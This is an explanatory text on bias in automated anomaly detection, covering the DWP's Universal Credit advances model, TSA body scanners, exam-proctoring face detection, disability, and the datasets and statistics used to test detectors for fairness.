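People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an official record from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes a supervised classifier that assesses these requests. An internal analysis, which the department released to the legal charity Public Law Project, found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department nonetheless saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment", according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then concluded that the department had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning.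 Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department promised to publish its analyses.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with the largest one on two measures: how often the model referred a request to an official, and how often the official then refused the advance, which the department counts as a correct referral. The second comparison is a ratio of the two groups' precisions, meaning the shares of their referrals that were correct.

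| Group | Compared with | Referrals | Correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Did not report one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

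For claimants aged 45 and over, the model made more referrals and a smaller share of them were correct. The department acknowledges that the model does not work as well as it should for this age group, and decided to retrain it. The oldest group, with a figure of 49, makes up only 0.1% of the data, and its members can claim only through a younger partner or after a transfer from older tax credits. Even so, this supervised model performed very badly on a small and unusual group.

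The model referred requests from non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as those from UK nationals, and about the same share of referrals turned out to be correct in both groups. The department describes this as an inconsistency that retraining should reduce, and it still sees "minimal" concern about discrimination. But these figures also mean that non-UK nationals had about 2.3 times as many wrong referrals of legitimate applicants per request.

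The department's test is misleadingly reassuring about couples. It compares their referral rate and precision (the share of referrals that are correct) with those of single claimants, and counts the result as good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. For couples, both are below 1. Suppose the model refers 1% of single claimants' requests and 40% of these referrals are correct. It then wrongly refers 0.60% of their requests. For couples, it refers 0.83% of requests and only 9.6% of these referrals are correct, so it wrongly refers 0.75%. The assessment does not give the actual precision. If it is above about 21% for single claimants, the model wrongly referred a larger share of requests from couples than from single claimants, although it referred a smaller share overall.

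Public Law Project lists disabled people among those the system discriminated against, but in 2024–25 the model referred people who reported an illness far less often than others. The department points out that a reported illness is not the same as a disability in British law, so these figures are not enough to determine how the model treats disabled people.

Some of the department's defence is solid. Officials receive a mixture of high-risk and randomly chosen requests without being told which is which. This guards against officials simply trusting the model, and it gives the department a fair basis for its finding that the model is 2.9 times as good as random selection. A legitimate applicant whom the model refers typically waits one day longer for the money, which is much less serious than the home visits in Rotterdam. The department also argues that fraudsters lie about who they are,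 so frequent referrals in a group need not reflect the behaviour of its real members. That could explain the results for younger people, whose referrals were more often correct, but not those for older people.

DWP told Parliament that the direct savings were less than £5.0 million over three years, from around 7,000 rejected requests. In 2024–25 alone, it paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing much more fraud indirectly.

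Nationality does not appear to be an input to the model. The Independent Monitoring Authority, which oversees the rights of European citizens in Britain, visited the department and saw confidential information about the model. It said this assured it that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model" (IMA, 2026). The ratio of 2.27 could still arise if other features act as proxies for nationality, or if fraudulent requests are more common among those made in the name of foreign nationals. The roughly equal precision is consistent with either explanation.

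In October 2026, the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims such models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals officials had upheld, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. Lilian Greenwood's answer for the government on 22 October, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), said that the department does not use machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". She gave none of the figures. Her statement may be narrowly accurate, since the advances model sends payment requests to an official for review, and a refused advance does not end the claim itself. But she did not mention the ratios by age that the department had already published for that model.

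Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews, in which staff check whether an existing award is correct. The department says staff will make all the decisions, but researchers warn that some claimants could be disadvantaged. The October answer may again be true in a narrow sense, because an accuracy review is not formally a fraud investigation.

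The reviews reach far more people than the home visits in Rotterdam did. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) interviewed 22 people who had been reviewed, and they expect the reviews to cover millions of claimants in the coming years. The fairness figures for the advances model cannot be applied to these reviews. A review examines an award that someone may already live on, so a wrong selection could harm an honest claimant considerably more than a day's delay would.

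## Body scanners, exam monitoring and disability: observational studies and complaints

Most of the evidence on airport body scanners and exam-monitoring software comes from officers, passengers and complaint files, with a few laboratory tests and a study of university exams. This is because the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has not recorded whom its scanners flag and what happens next, and companies that sell exam-monitoring software rarely publish their records. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions could compare age groups because it records whom its model refers and what happens to each request.

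### How a scanner finds something unusual on a body

The National Academies' *Airport Passenger Screening Using Millimeter Wave Machines* (2017) describes the standard American scanner. The passenger stands still with arms raised while two masts of antennas swing around the booth in about 1.3 seconds. The antennas send out radio waves, which pass through clothing and bounce off skin, metal and other dense materials. One mast records about 86,000 measurements of the front of the body, and the other records as many of the back. Software searches these measurements and either displays "OK" or marks a spot on a generic human figure.

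According to another National Academies text, an explosive can stand out as an anomaly because it reflects the waves differently from a human body. Material alone doesn't explain why the officer's choice of the male or female button mattered, since skin reflects the waves in much the same way in both cases. ProPublica reported that the software at the time was programmed to look for a penis on passengers scanned as male and breasts on passengers scanned as female, so it compared passengers with an expected shape for each sex as well as an expected material.

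Lead officers at one airport told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the body scanner registers anything that differs from its standard algorithm as a potential threat (*Aviation Security*, 2022).

Some people's bodies fit neither the male nor the female setting on a scanner. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and transgender, describes going through the scanner at Detroit airport in June 2017. The machine marked the groin if the officer pressed the female button and the chest if the officer pressed the male button. Costanza-Chock attributes this to statistical norms for male and female bodies in the manufacturer's data. That is a reasonable guess, but the manufacturer has not confirmed it.

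A more complete system would also assess whether the object it detected was a threat, and could then ignore a prosthesis. At the checkpoint, officers do this by hand. A TSA officer in Texas told ProPublica, "we officers have to do what the machine can't."

### Which passengers set off alarms

The best evidence on alarm rates comes from laboratory tests of the scanners, which GAO described in 2014. The false alarm rate was higher for overweight and obese people than for people of normal weight, and it was also higher when people wore turbans or wigs. GAO's public account does not give the size of these differences. Because the tests took place in a laboratory, they rule out unequal treatment by officers and a greater tendency for passengers with bad experiences to report them, both of which are hard to exclude at an airport.

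The evidence on transgender passengers and Black women's hair comes from people who use the scanners or pass through them. In 2021 and 2022, GAO visited four airports and held 12 discussion groups with officers. Officers in every group had seen the scanners alarm frequently on transgender passengers or people with religious headwear or coarse hair. They also said the scanners cannot adequately screen coarse hair or heavy braids. GAO cautions that the interviews do not represent the country, because it chose the airports for their size and complaint numbers, among other factors. Still, officers have little reason to invent false alarms, which make more work for them.

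The TSA seems to have accepted that there was a problem with hair. In 2018 it asked manufacturers for ideas "to improve screening of headwear and hair in compliance with Title VI", the law against racial discrimination in federally funded programmes. But a senior official told ProPublica that hair searches were not discriminatory, and added that she was white and had her hair searched every time she flew.

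Her experience is compatible with a racial disparity. Toni Moss, another white passenger, said that officers sometimes searched her hair when it was curly, but not when she had straightened it. If the scanner reacts to thick or voluminous hair, it will flag some white women and a larger share of Black women. Nelson, of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund, made a similar point to the House Homeland Security Committee in 2019. The searches fall disproportionately on Black women, even though the machine does not appear to classify anyone by race.

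Better software would not prevent every hair search, because TSA rules also let officers search hair without an alarm if it looks as if it could hide something. Officers searched Jazzmen Knoderer's hair on three trips in a row, and she told ProPublica that she had not gone through a scanner or metal detector beforehand.

A representative of the Sikh Coalition told Congress in 2019 that Sikh passengers are "virtually guaranteed" extra screening because of their turbans, according to GAO. Laboratory tests support the direction of this claim. The representative also said that when other travellers repeatedly see a supposedly neutral machine flag people in turbans, it can reinforce the stereotype that such people are dangerous, a harm that false positive rates don't measure.

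Disabled passengers can also receive extra screening, either because the scanner flags a prosthesis as an anomaly or because it cannot scan them at all. The machine cannot scan people who are unable to hold their arms above their heads, so the TSA sends them to a metal detector instead. Advocates for disabled people say that wheelchair users have to undergo a pat-down and may wait a long time for an officer of the same sex.

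### Why complaints do not give a rate

Passengers filed 34,542 complaints of discrimination against the TSA from 2016 to 2021, by GAO's count. In 2021, they filed about nine for every million passengers screened. This complaint rate is not a reliable estimate of how often discrimination occurs.

Complaint files may miss many of the problems that transgender travellers have at airport security. In a 2015 survey of 27,715 transgender Americans, 53% had gone through airport security in the previous year, and 43% of those, or about 6,300 people, had experienced at least one problem there related to their gender. In the following year, the TSA received 131 complaints about the screening of transgender passengers. Even if every complaint had come from someone in the survey, there would have been only about one for every 48 people who had a problem. The 43% cannot be read as an alarm rate, because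 it includes problems such as an identity document that does not match the traveller's appearance.

ProPublica asked transgender and gender-nonconforming people about their experiences and found a smaller but still large gap. Of the 174 who replied, 14 had filed a complaint. Others said they didn't know how to file one, feared outing themselves or didn't want to relive the experience.

ProPublica also found that 298 civil rights complaints, or 5% of those from January 2016 to April 2019, concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up slightly less than 1% of the population. This share depends on both how often scanners flag transgender people and how often an alarm leads to a complaint. Scanners might flag them about five times as often as others, or only twice as often if each alarm is two and a half times as likely to lead to a complaint, which is plausible when the alarm leads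 to a search of the groin. The 5% may also be too low, because the TSA filed Olivia's complaint under "sex/gender/gender identity – not transgender", a category that held another 15% of complaints.

Complaints of racial discrimination in hair searches rose from 73 in 2017 to 105 in 2018, but a widely read *Cosmopolitan* article on the subject in 2018 may have encouraged people to complain. Of the 720 people who answered ProPublica's request for accounts of hair searches, 313 were white and 311 were Black. These numbers are weak evidence of how often officers search either group, because readers chose whether to respond.

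Individual accounts are much better evidence of how a harm occurs than of how often it does. They are especially useful when only one thing changes between two scans. An officer told ProPublica that she routinely asked passengers whether she had scanned them correctly and, if not, repeated the scan with the other gender button. Cases like these, and those of the women whom officers scanned as male, are good evidence that the button affects the result, even though nobody knows how many there have been.

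To estimate alarm rates, the TSA would need to record each passenger's group, whether the scanner alarmed and what the search found, for a sample of passengers. In 2022 it did not collect data across all airports on the number of alarms, their position on the body or the characteristics of the people searched. Officials cited limited resources, privacy and unreliable data, although officials at two airports told GAO that collecting some of this information could be feasible. GAO had noted eight years earlier that the scanners were required to count scans and alarms and to log where on the body each alarm occurred.

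The TSA screens more than 1.5 million people a day, and a fairly small sample of them would be enough to test for unequal search rates. If officers searched 27% of one group and 40% of another, observing about 200 passengers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Until the TSA collects such data, its statement that it has found no evidence of discrimination in hair searches is only weak evidence that there is none.

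### The scanner without a gender button

The TSA began to change its procedures and software in 2022. In June it clarified that officers could repeat a scan with the other button if a passenger told them the first choice was wrong. This helps a transgender woman whose body matches the software's model of a man, though she must tell a stranger at a checkpoint that she is transgender. It does not help someone like Costanza-Chock, who sets off the alarm with either button.

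The larger change was new software with a single "scan" button for everyone. TSA (2022) announced that it had received $18.6 million to finish, test and install it. A single expectation for all bodies has to allow for more variation than two separate ones. Unless the software also gets better at distinguishing flesh from other materials, it must either miss more real objects in the chest and groin or raise more alarms there. Groin searches increased in early tests at two airports. TSA officials told GAO that they had fixed this and that later tests showed no significant increase.

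By June 2023 the new software was running at about 340 airports. GAO reported in its follow-up that, in a check of around 20 of them, officers patted down about 27% of passengers, compared with about 52% in the 2022 fiscal year. The drop is large, but the two figures may come from different airports and seasons, and the TSA did not break them down by group. If transgender people are about 1% of passengers, officers could still have searched all of them, and those searches would account for only one of the 27 percentage points.

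The agency also introduced a form that records the cause of any extra screening and whether the passenger wore a head covering or used a wheelchair. If officers complete the form for everyone they observe, including those who get no extra screening, it could provide the first alarm rates for these two groups. The form would also have to record gender identity to provide rates for transgender passengers, and race or hair type to provide them for Black women.

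Even with fewer alarms, each one may now do more harm. In February 2025, the TSA began to assign pat-downs by the "biological sex" of both traveller and officer, according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press. The officer who said in 2017 that a man would have to search Olivia was breaking TSA rules, but the new policy seems to require a male officer.

### When exam software loses a student's face

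Exam-monitoring software uses the student's webcam. Respondus Monitor, which at least 1,500 American universities use, flags events such as a missing face, a second person or an interrupted internet connection. A proprietary algorithm combines the flags into a "priority score" of low, medium or high, and students with high scores appear at the top of the instructor's list.

The most complete study of its output is *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022), by Yoder-Himes and colleagues at the University of Louisville. They collected the reports on 357 students from one exam in each of four large science and technology courses in autumn 2020. They classified each student's skin tone from a photograph and obtained race and sex from university data. The figures below are averages per student.

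| | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Flags of any kind | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| Flags for "missing from frame" | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of exam time flagged | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Share of exam time with face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |

Students with darker skin were also significantly more likely to get a medium or high priority score. The clearest racial difference was between Black students, whom the software flagged for an average of 2.80 minutes, and white students, whom it flagged for 0.85 minutes.

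Most of the gap comes from failed face detection. Students with darker skin had 4.88 more flags than students with lighter skin, and 3.96 of these were for a face missing from the frame. The software failed to find a face for 22% of the exam in the darker group and 8% in the lighter group, a ratio of 2.75, but the ratio for "missing from frame" flags was 5.8. One likely reason for the higher ratio is that the software flags only longer detection failures. As in the earlier calculations with bell curves, a moderate difference in a measurement can become a much larger difference in how often each group crosses a threshold.

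Yoder-Himes and colleagues checked whether students with darker skin had cheated or left their seats more often. In the 298 videos that were still available, they found no significant differences between groups in apparent cheating, background noise or moving out of view. They saw possible cheating in only 12 videos, too few for a useful comparison of rates. Eight of these students had a low priority score, and their median number of flags was two. If the software's flags track cheating this poorly, a difference in cheating is unlikely to explain the gap in flags. However, the researchers could see each student's skin colour as they judged the videos, and they noted only whether a student had left the frame, not how often.

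Lighting may have played some part. Students with darker or medium skin were slightly more likely to be lit from behind or from the side. Companies that sell such software advise students with darker skin to put more light on their faces. Yoder-Himes and colleagues criticise this advice because it reminds these students, just before an exam, that the software treats them differently. Extra light doesn't always work either. The law student Areeb Khan told The Christian Science Monitor that when he tried to take a practice bar exam, the program Examplify failed to identify his face and reported poor lighting as the cause. He tried adding light and moving to the bathroom, the brightest room in his New York apartment, but neither helped.

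The results for sex are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Men and women did not differ significantly on most measures, though the software detected men's faces slightly less often. The researchers conclude that women with the darkest skin fared worst, far worse than men with similar skin. Those women received 5.6 times as many flags as women with lighter skin, but the software detected their faces for only slightly less of the exam than it did the darker-skinned men's (78% versus 81%). These groups included only 24 women and 17 men. A real disparity can easily fail to reach significance in a group of 17, so the lack of significant results for the men is poor evidence that the software treated them better. The women also had more internet interruptions, which could explain some of their extra flags.

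Skin tone was also difficult to classify. Two researchers who rated the same 40 photographs on a six-point scale chose the same category only 47% of the time, although they were almost always within one category of each other. The study therefore merged the six categories into three. Rating errors like these usually make differences between groups look smaller, so they are unlikely to have produced a fivefold gap.

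These findings cover one product as it was in 2020, and the company may have improved it since. The study also did not track what instructors did with the flags. University records showed that the software's output had been supporting evidence in only three reported cheating cases and the main evidence in none. But instructors told the researchers that they often relied on it informally and rarely reported such cases, so most of its influence probably went unrecorded.

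### Accurate measurements of unusual behaviour

A program that loses track of a dark-skinned student's face has made a measurement error, which better face detection would reduce. But software can also measure a student correctly and treat the result as suspicious. Proctorio risks this by comparing each student with other exam attempts. Hybrid Pedagogy, an education journal, warns that eye tracking may flag students who are blind or autistic, or who have nystagmus, which makes the eyes move involuntarily. Monitoring software may also flag students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder for restlessness, and others for reading questions aloud.

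These warnings follow from how the software works and don't show how often such students are flagged. Yoder-Himes and colleagues did not record disability. If the warnings are right, a better camera would not help, and one that tracks involuntary eye movements more precisely may even lead the software to flag them more consistently. The designer would have to change what counts as suspicious, or the university would have to let the student take the exam another way.

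The TSA also trains some airport officers to spot anomalies without software, by looking for behaviour outside an "environmental baseline", such as a change in how someone breathes or swallows. A representative of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network told GAO that autistic passengers may be picked out because they fidget or avoid eye contact. A Sikh representative pointed out that people in many South Asian cultures avoid eye contact with officials out of respect.

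The evidence that these behaviours reveal bad intentions is poor. A hearing record from the U.S. House of Representatives (2019) cites GAO's finding that the TSA lacked valid scientific evidence for nearly 80% of the behaviours on its list. It also reports that GAO reviewed 3,700 civil rights complaints and found potential indicators of discrimination in more than 1,000. These indicators do not establish that discrimination occurred, and the complaints do not show how often officers picked out autistic passengers. By then, the TSA had abolished the specialist officer role responsible for this work, and referrals had fallen from 13,187 in 2016 to 506 in 2018.

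### Why disability resists group statistics

Shari Trewin, then a researcher at IBM, argued in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) that disability differs from race, sex and age in two ways that matter for fairness tests. Disabilities are extremely diverse, and people adapt to them differently. Many people also keep a disability private because disclosing it can lead to discrimination.

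Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, illustrates the diversity with what she calls a human starburst. If every person's needs are a point on a chart, about 80% of the points crowd into a fifth of the space and the other 20% scatter across the rest. The 80/20 split is an illustration rather than a measurement, but taken literally it would make the centre 16 times as dense as the outskirts, and the average anomaly score about ln 16, or 2.8, higher in the outskirts than in the centre. People on the edge of the starburst are far from one another as well as from the majority, unlike group B in the earlier theory, which was small but formed its own cluster.

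Suppose ten disabled people each differ from the average person by 5 units, each on a different feature. Any two of them are then about 7.1 units apart, farther than either is from the average person. A detector therefore learns almost nothing about the tenth person from data on the other nine.

Training on more members of a broad category can make matters worse for people who are unusual within it. Treviranus describes testing simulated self-driving vehicles with the case of a friend who pushes her wheelchair backwards with her feet. The simulated vehicles would have run her over. After the developers trained the systems on more wheelchair users, the systems made the same mistake with greater confidence, presumably because most wheelchair users move forwards. This is an anecdote about prediction systems, not an experiment on anomaly detectors.

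The argument is strongest for rare conditions and unusual combinations. Some disabled people have enough in common for a detector to learn from. For example, a scanner could probably learn to recognise a common type of artificial leg. Better training data could therefore still help some disabled people.

Passengers with different disabilities face different risks at airport checkpoints, so a single alarm rate for all disabled passengers would not describe any group well. In 2021, passengers made about 25,100 requests for help through TSA Cares, the TSA's support service. GAO lists the most frequent reasons as autism, use of a wheelchair or scooter, other mobility disabilities, cognitive or developmental disabilities, and diabetes. An autistic passenger may seem nervous to an officer, a wheelchair user may be unable to use the scanner, and a person with diabetes may be carrying medical supplies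 that need a separate check.

In 2019, the TSA received 2,872 complaints in its four largest disability categories, compared with 1,175 about racial profiling. The largest disability category, medication and medical supplies, had 939 complaints. These figures are good evidence that screening is hard on disabled passengers, but many of the complaints have nothing to do with an anomaly score.

An average can also hide a severe problem in one small group. For example, exam software might wrongly flag 5% of students without disabilities. Among 100 disabled students, it might wrongly flag 60% of the ten who have nystagmus and 5% of the other 90. The overall rate for disabled students would be 10.5%, about twice the rate for students without disabilities, but students with nystagmus would be flagged 12 times as often as students without disabilities.

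If only 30 of the 100 have told the university about their disability, and they are a typical mix, about three of them will be flagged. If the true rate were 5%, three or more of the 30 would still be flagged by chance nearly one time in five, so the university would have no statistical reason to suspect a problem, even though six students with nystagmus would each know what had happened to them. For groups this small, a complaint that explains how the software failed may be the first usable evidence, because a significant difference in flag rates might never appear.

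Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body, included part of this argument in a standard it published in 2025, *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The standard covers whether disabled people can use AI systems and whether the systems treat them equitably, including when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about them. It is voluntary unless the government adopts it in regulations, so a disabled student or traveller cannot yet rely on it alone to challenge a flag.

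## Benchmarks: what a fair test of a detector requires

To test whether a detector treats groups equally, researchers need data that show which group each person belongs to and who the true cases are. Airports and fraud offices rarely release such data. Researchers therefore usually reuse a dataset collected for another purpose and pick an uncommon label in it to stand for the anomaly.

### Borrowed datasets and stand-in anomalies

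The usual sources of test data are census records, credit files, criminal records and photographs of celebrities. Some stand-ins for outliers are odder than the high earners and "plain" faces mentioned earlier. Liu and colleagues counted places as outliers if their crime rate was above 0.5 on the dataset's own scale. In one test, Shekhar and colleagues used advertisements on web pages as outliers. Advertisements have no sex or race, so they assigned each item at random to one of two groups. Any gap between random groups is due to chance, so this test cannot show that a detector removes a real bias.

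Two detectors tested on data from the same source, such as COMPAS, may also have been given quite different tasks. Chouldechova analysed the COMPAS records of 6,150 defendants, Zhang and Davidson used 3,878 and Wu and colleagues about 2,100. Wu and colleagues count 17% of defendants as anomalies, far below the share who reoffended in Chouldechova's data. *Unsupervised Surrogate Anomaly Detection* (2025) also uses COMPAS but compares defendants by age, split at 25.

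The original datasets also have flaws. In *Turning the Tables*, Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) point out that the popular census dataset dates from 1994 and that no real agency needs to predict whose income exceeds $50,000. The German Credit dataset describes people who applied for loans between 1973 and 1975, and it combines sex and marital status in one column in a way that prevents researchers from recovering an applicant's sex. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), which assembles 44 datasets as a broader alternative, adds that the results of fairness methods depend strongly on how researchers process the data. The split into training and test sets also affects the results, according to an earlier comparison cited in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026).

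### A disparity built into the answers

A stand-in label for anomalies can create a disparity before any detector runs. Wu and colleagues' version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, groups people by sex and labels them as normal or anomalous depending on whether their faces are tagged "attractive". The label marks 4,008 of 41,919 people in the larger group as anomalies (9.6%) and 1,142 of 7,300 in the smaller group (15.6%).

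Anomalies are about 1.6 times as common in the smaller group, so a perfect detector would flag its members about 1.6 times as often and fail a test of statistical parity. With the 5,000 flags that Wu and colleagues allowed, a detector that flagged both groups at the same rate would have to miss at least 400 of the smaller group's anomalies and wrongly flag at least 250 people in the larger group. However, if the people who tagged the photographs judged one sex more harshly, a detector would score as more accurate by reproducing that judgement.

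Wu and colleagues compare true positive rates instead of flag rates, so a perfect detector would pass their test. But those rates still depend on the tags.

Shekhar and colleagues resampled their data to equalise base rates across groups, which removed a difficulty that real data usually contain. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found unequal outcome rates across groups in all four standard datasets it used.

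Researchers can also insert anomalies themselves, so they know exactly which cases are anomalous. *Enhancing Fairness in Autoencoders for Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection*, a 2025 study of detectors that work on networks of linked records, added clusters of artificial outliers to German credit, bail and credit data until they made up 5% of each network. This test cannot measure how well a detector finds real fraudsters in each group.

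### The Bank Account Fraud datasets

Jesus and colleagues, most of whom worked at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, built a suite of six datasets to test fairness in fraud detection. They based it on real online applications to open an account at a large consumer bank. Fraudsters apply under a stolen or invented identity, then max out the credit line or use the account to receive illicit payments. A false positive means the bank refuses an account to an honest person.

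The bank's records are private, so the published ones are artificial. Jesus and colleagues added random noise to the originals, grouped ages and incomes into bands, and trained a generative adversarial network to produce records resembling real ones. Each dataset has a million applications over eight months, with 30 features, and about 1.1% are fraudulent. Age, income and employment status can serve as protected attributes, and the main comparison is between applicants over 50 and everyone else.

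The suite has a base version and five variants with a controlled bias. Models are trained on the first six months of data and tested on the last two. Where a table cell has two figures, the second applies to the test months.

| Dataset | Share over 50 | Fraud rate, 50 and under | Fraud rate, over 50 | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | Resembles the bank's data |
| Variant I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Smaller minority |
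| Variant II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Wide gap in fraud rates |
| Variant III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud easier to spot among the younger |
| Variant IV | 50% | 0.3%, then 1.5% | 1.7%, then 1.5% | Gap in fraud rates disappears |
| Variant V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud stops being easier to spot among the younger |

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 versions of LightGBM, a common supervised model made of decision trees, on each dataset. They set the threshold so that each model wrongly flagged 5% of all legitimate applicants, then divided the lower of the two groups' false positive rates by the higher. On the base data, the models that caught the most fraud had a ratio of about 0.3. Given the group sizes in the table, these models wrongly flagged about 11% of legitimate applicants over 50 and 3.3% of the others.

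Many models were fairer on Variant I, even though its minority group is smaller. On Variant II the ratios were about the same as on the base data, which surprised Jesus and colleagues because the gap in fraud rates is much wider. But both variants change the group sizes and the fraud rates at once, so the two effects could have offset each other. The variants that change over time allow cleaner comparisons. Variant IV closely resembles Variant II until the test months, when the gap in fraud rates disappears, and models caught less fraud on it. The drop in fraud caught was much larger from Variant III to Variant V, and fairness did not improve. The best models on the base data were often not the best on these variants, so testing on a fixed population can lead to choosing the wrong model.

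The labels are better than those in most welfare files. A bank learns the truth only about applicants it accepts, but this one had rejected few before the data began, mainly for legal reasons or because they did not qualify for the card. The artificial records are weaker. Jesus and colleagues checked that each feature, and the correlations between features, resembled the originals, but these checks could miss the loss of rare combinations of features, which matter most in anomaly detection.

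Each variant is also a single random draw. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022), a related study of over 500,000 real applications, generated ten versions of each injected bias, which shows how much results vary by chance.

Researchers have kept using the suite since 2025, mostly in their own ways. *Fair for a few* (2025) puts people aged exactly 50 in the older group, whereas Jesus and colleagues put them in the younger one. Since the data store age in bands, this small change could move a whole band of applicants from one group to the other. *Reinforcement-Guided Hyper-Heuristic Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) also compares "rich" with "poor" applicants and "stable" with "unstable" employment. *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* (2026) uses the base version to test whether a prediction changes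 with a person's age. All three studies concern supervised models, so they don't show how unsupervised detectors would perform on the same data.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a test includes 200 normal members of a group, and the detector's true false positive rate for that group is 5%. On average it will flag ten of them, but another 200 people from the same group could easily give four or sixteen. The 95% margin of error is

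1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 0.030

or 3 percentage points either way. A detector that treats two groups identically could therefore appear to flag 3% of one and 7% of the other. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a margin of 1 point takes about 1,800.

True positive rates are harder to estimate because true cases are rare. If the same group contains ten true cases and the detector catches six, the margin of error is about 30 percentage points.

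Wu and colleagues' COMPAS data include only 39 anomalies in the smaller group, so detecting one more raises that group's true positive rate by 2.6 points. Their detector had an average gap of 5.8 points between groups, compared with 6.3 for a competing detector that doesn't account for fairness. The margin of error for the smaller group alone is about 15 points, so this comparison can't show which detector is fairer. The ranges they report come from three training runs on the same defendants and don't include this uncertainty.

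Small samples also make gaps look larger on average. A gap measured as an absolute difference cannot be negative, so chance differences in either direction count as unfairness. With 200 normal people in each of two groups and a true false-positive rate of 5% in both, the average measured gap is 1.7 percentage points. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of models that predict students' results, deals with this by reporting a confidence interval for each gap and comparing the gap with those that appear after shuffling the group labels.

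Groups get small quickly when they combine several attributes. Take a test with 10,000 normal people, of whom 12% are Black, half are women and 15% are over 65. If these attributes are independent, the test includes 90 older Black women. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector should flag four or five of them. Nine or more flags would be reason for concern, since chance alone would produce that many only about 4% of the time. But if the actual false positive rate for these women were 10%, the detector would still flag fewer than nine of them about 45% of the time. To estimate their rate to within 1 percentage point, researchers would need about 200,000 people in total, or to recruit older Black women specifically.

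Shekhar and colleagues did not train their detector on combined groups for a similar reason: small groups could make training unstable. They instead added a separate penalty for each attribute, and acknowledged that the detector may still be unfair to groups defined by a combination of attributes.

### Skewed combinations that look balanced

A detector can pass a fairness test on each attribute separately and still disproportionately flag people with particular combinations of attributes. Davidson and Ravi (2020) illustrate this in *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* with an example in which the detector flags four of eight people.

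| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Married men | 2 | 0 |
| Unmarried men | 0 | 2 |
| Married women | 0 | 2 |
| Unmarried women | 2 | 0 |

The detector flagged every married man and every unmarried woman, and nobody else. Yet half of the people it flagged were men and half were married, the same proportions as in the whole group.

Davidson and Ravi test for such patterns by searching for a description that separates flagged people from the rest, and they count the output as unfair if one exists. A description is a list of attributes joined by "or", such as "female or poor", and it fits anyone with at least one of them. In the strictest test, the description must fit everyone flagged and nobody else. In a looser test, it may also fit up to α people who were not flagged. In the loosest, it may also miss up to β flagged people, so it can pick out a small group that the detector treats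 badly.

Neither test fully captures the example. The strict test finds nothing, because the unflagged people include men, women, married people and unmarried people. The looser test can find "male or unmarried", which fits all four flagged people but also two of the others. To find married men, a tester would have to add "married man" as a separate attribute.

The strict search is easy because a computer can delete every attribute that any unflagged person has, then check whether the remaining ones fit everyone flagged. For both looser tests, Davidson and Ravi show that even deciding whether a description exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. They see this as an advantage because a detector cannot efficiently adjust its output to pass.

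In practice the protection is limited. Davidson and Ravi acknowledge that 20 yes-or-no attributes give only about a million possible lists, few enough for a computer to try them all. Their solver took less than four minutes on the slowest of eight standard outlier datasets. Having too few people in the data is usually a bigger obstacle than having too little computing power. Twenty attributes can divide a population into about a million combinations, most of them empty or nearly so, and searching that many will turn up patterns that arose by chance. Even among the eight people above, flagging four at random would fully flag two combinations and leave two untouched in 6 of 70 cases, or 9%.

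The tester must also decide how much imbalance is too much. One option Davidson and Ravi suggest is to set α to the number of people flagged. The test then finds a problem only if at least half of the people who fit a description were flagged. If the detector flags 5% of the population, that is ten times the average rate, so a group flagged at four times the average would pass. Davidson and Ravi leave the final judgement to a human expert, who can reject a description as harmless and search again.

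### Choices that can change the verdict

Any test of fairness involves settings like α, and many have nothing to do with how the detector treats people. The most obvious is the threshold, as the earlier example of unequal spread showed. Zhang and Davidson give a small example in which two detectors have the same ratio of flags between men and women at one threshold. The average distance between the men's and women's scores is about twice as large in one detector as in the other, so the ratios could easily differ at another threshold. Testers should use the threshold that the organisation will use, or show results for a range of thresholds.

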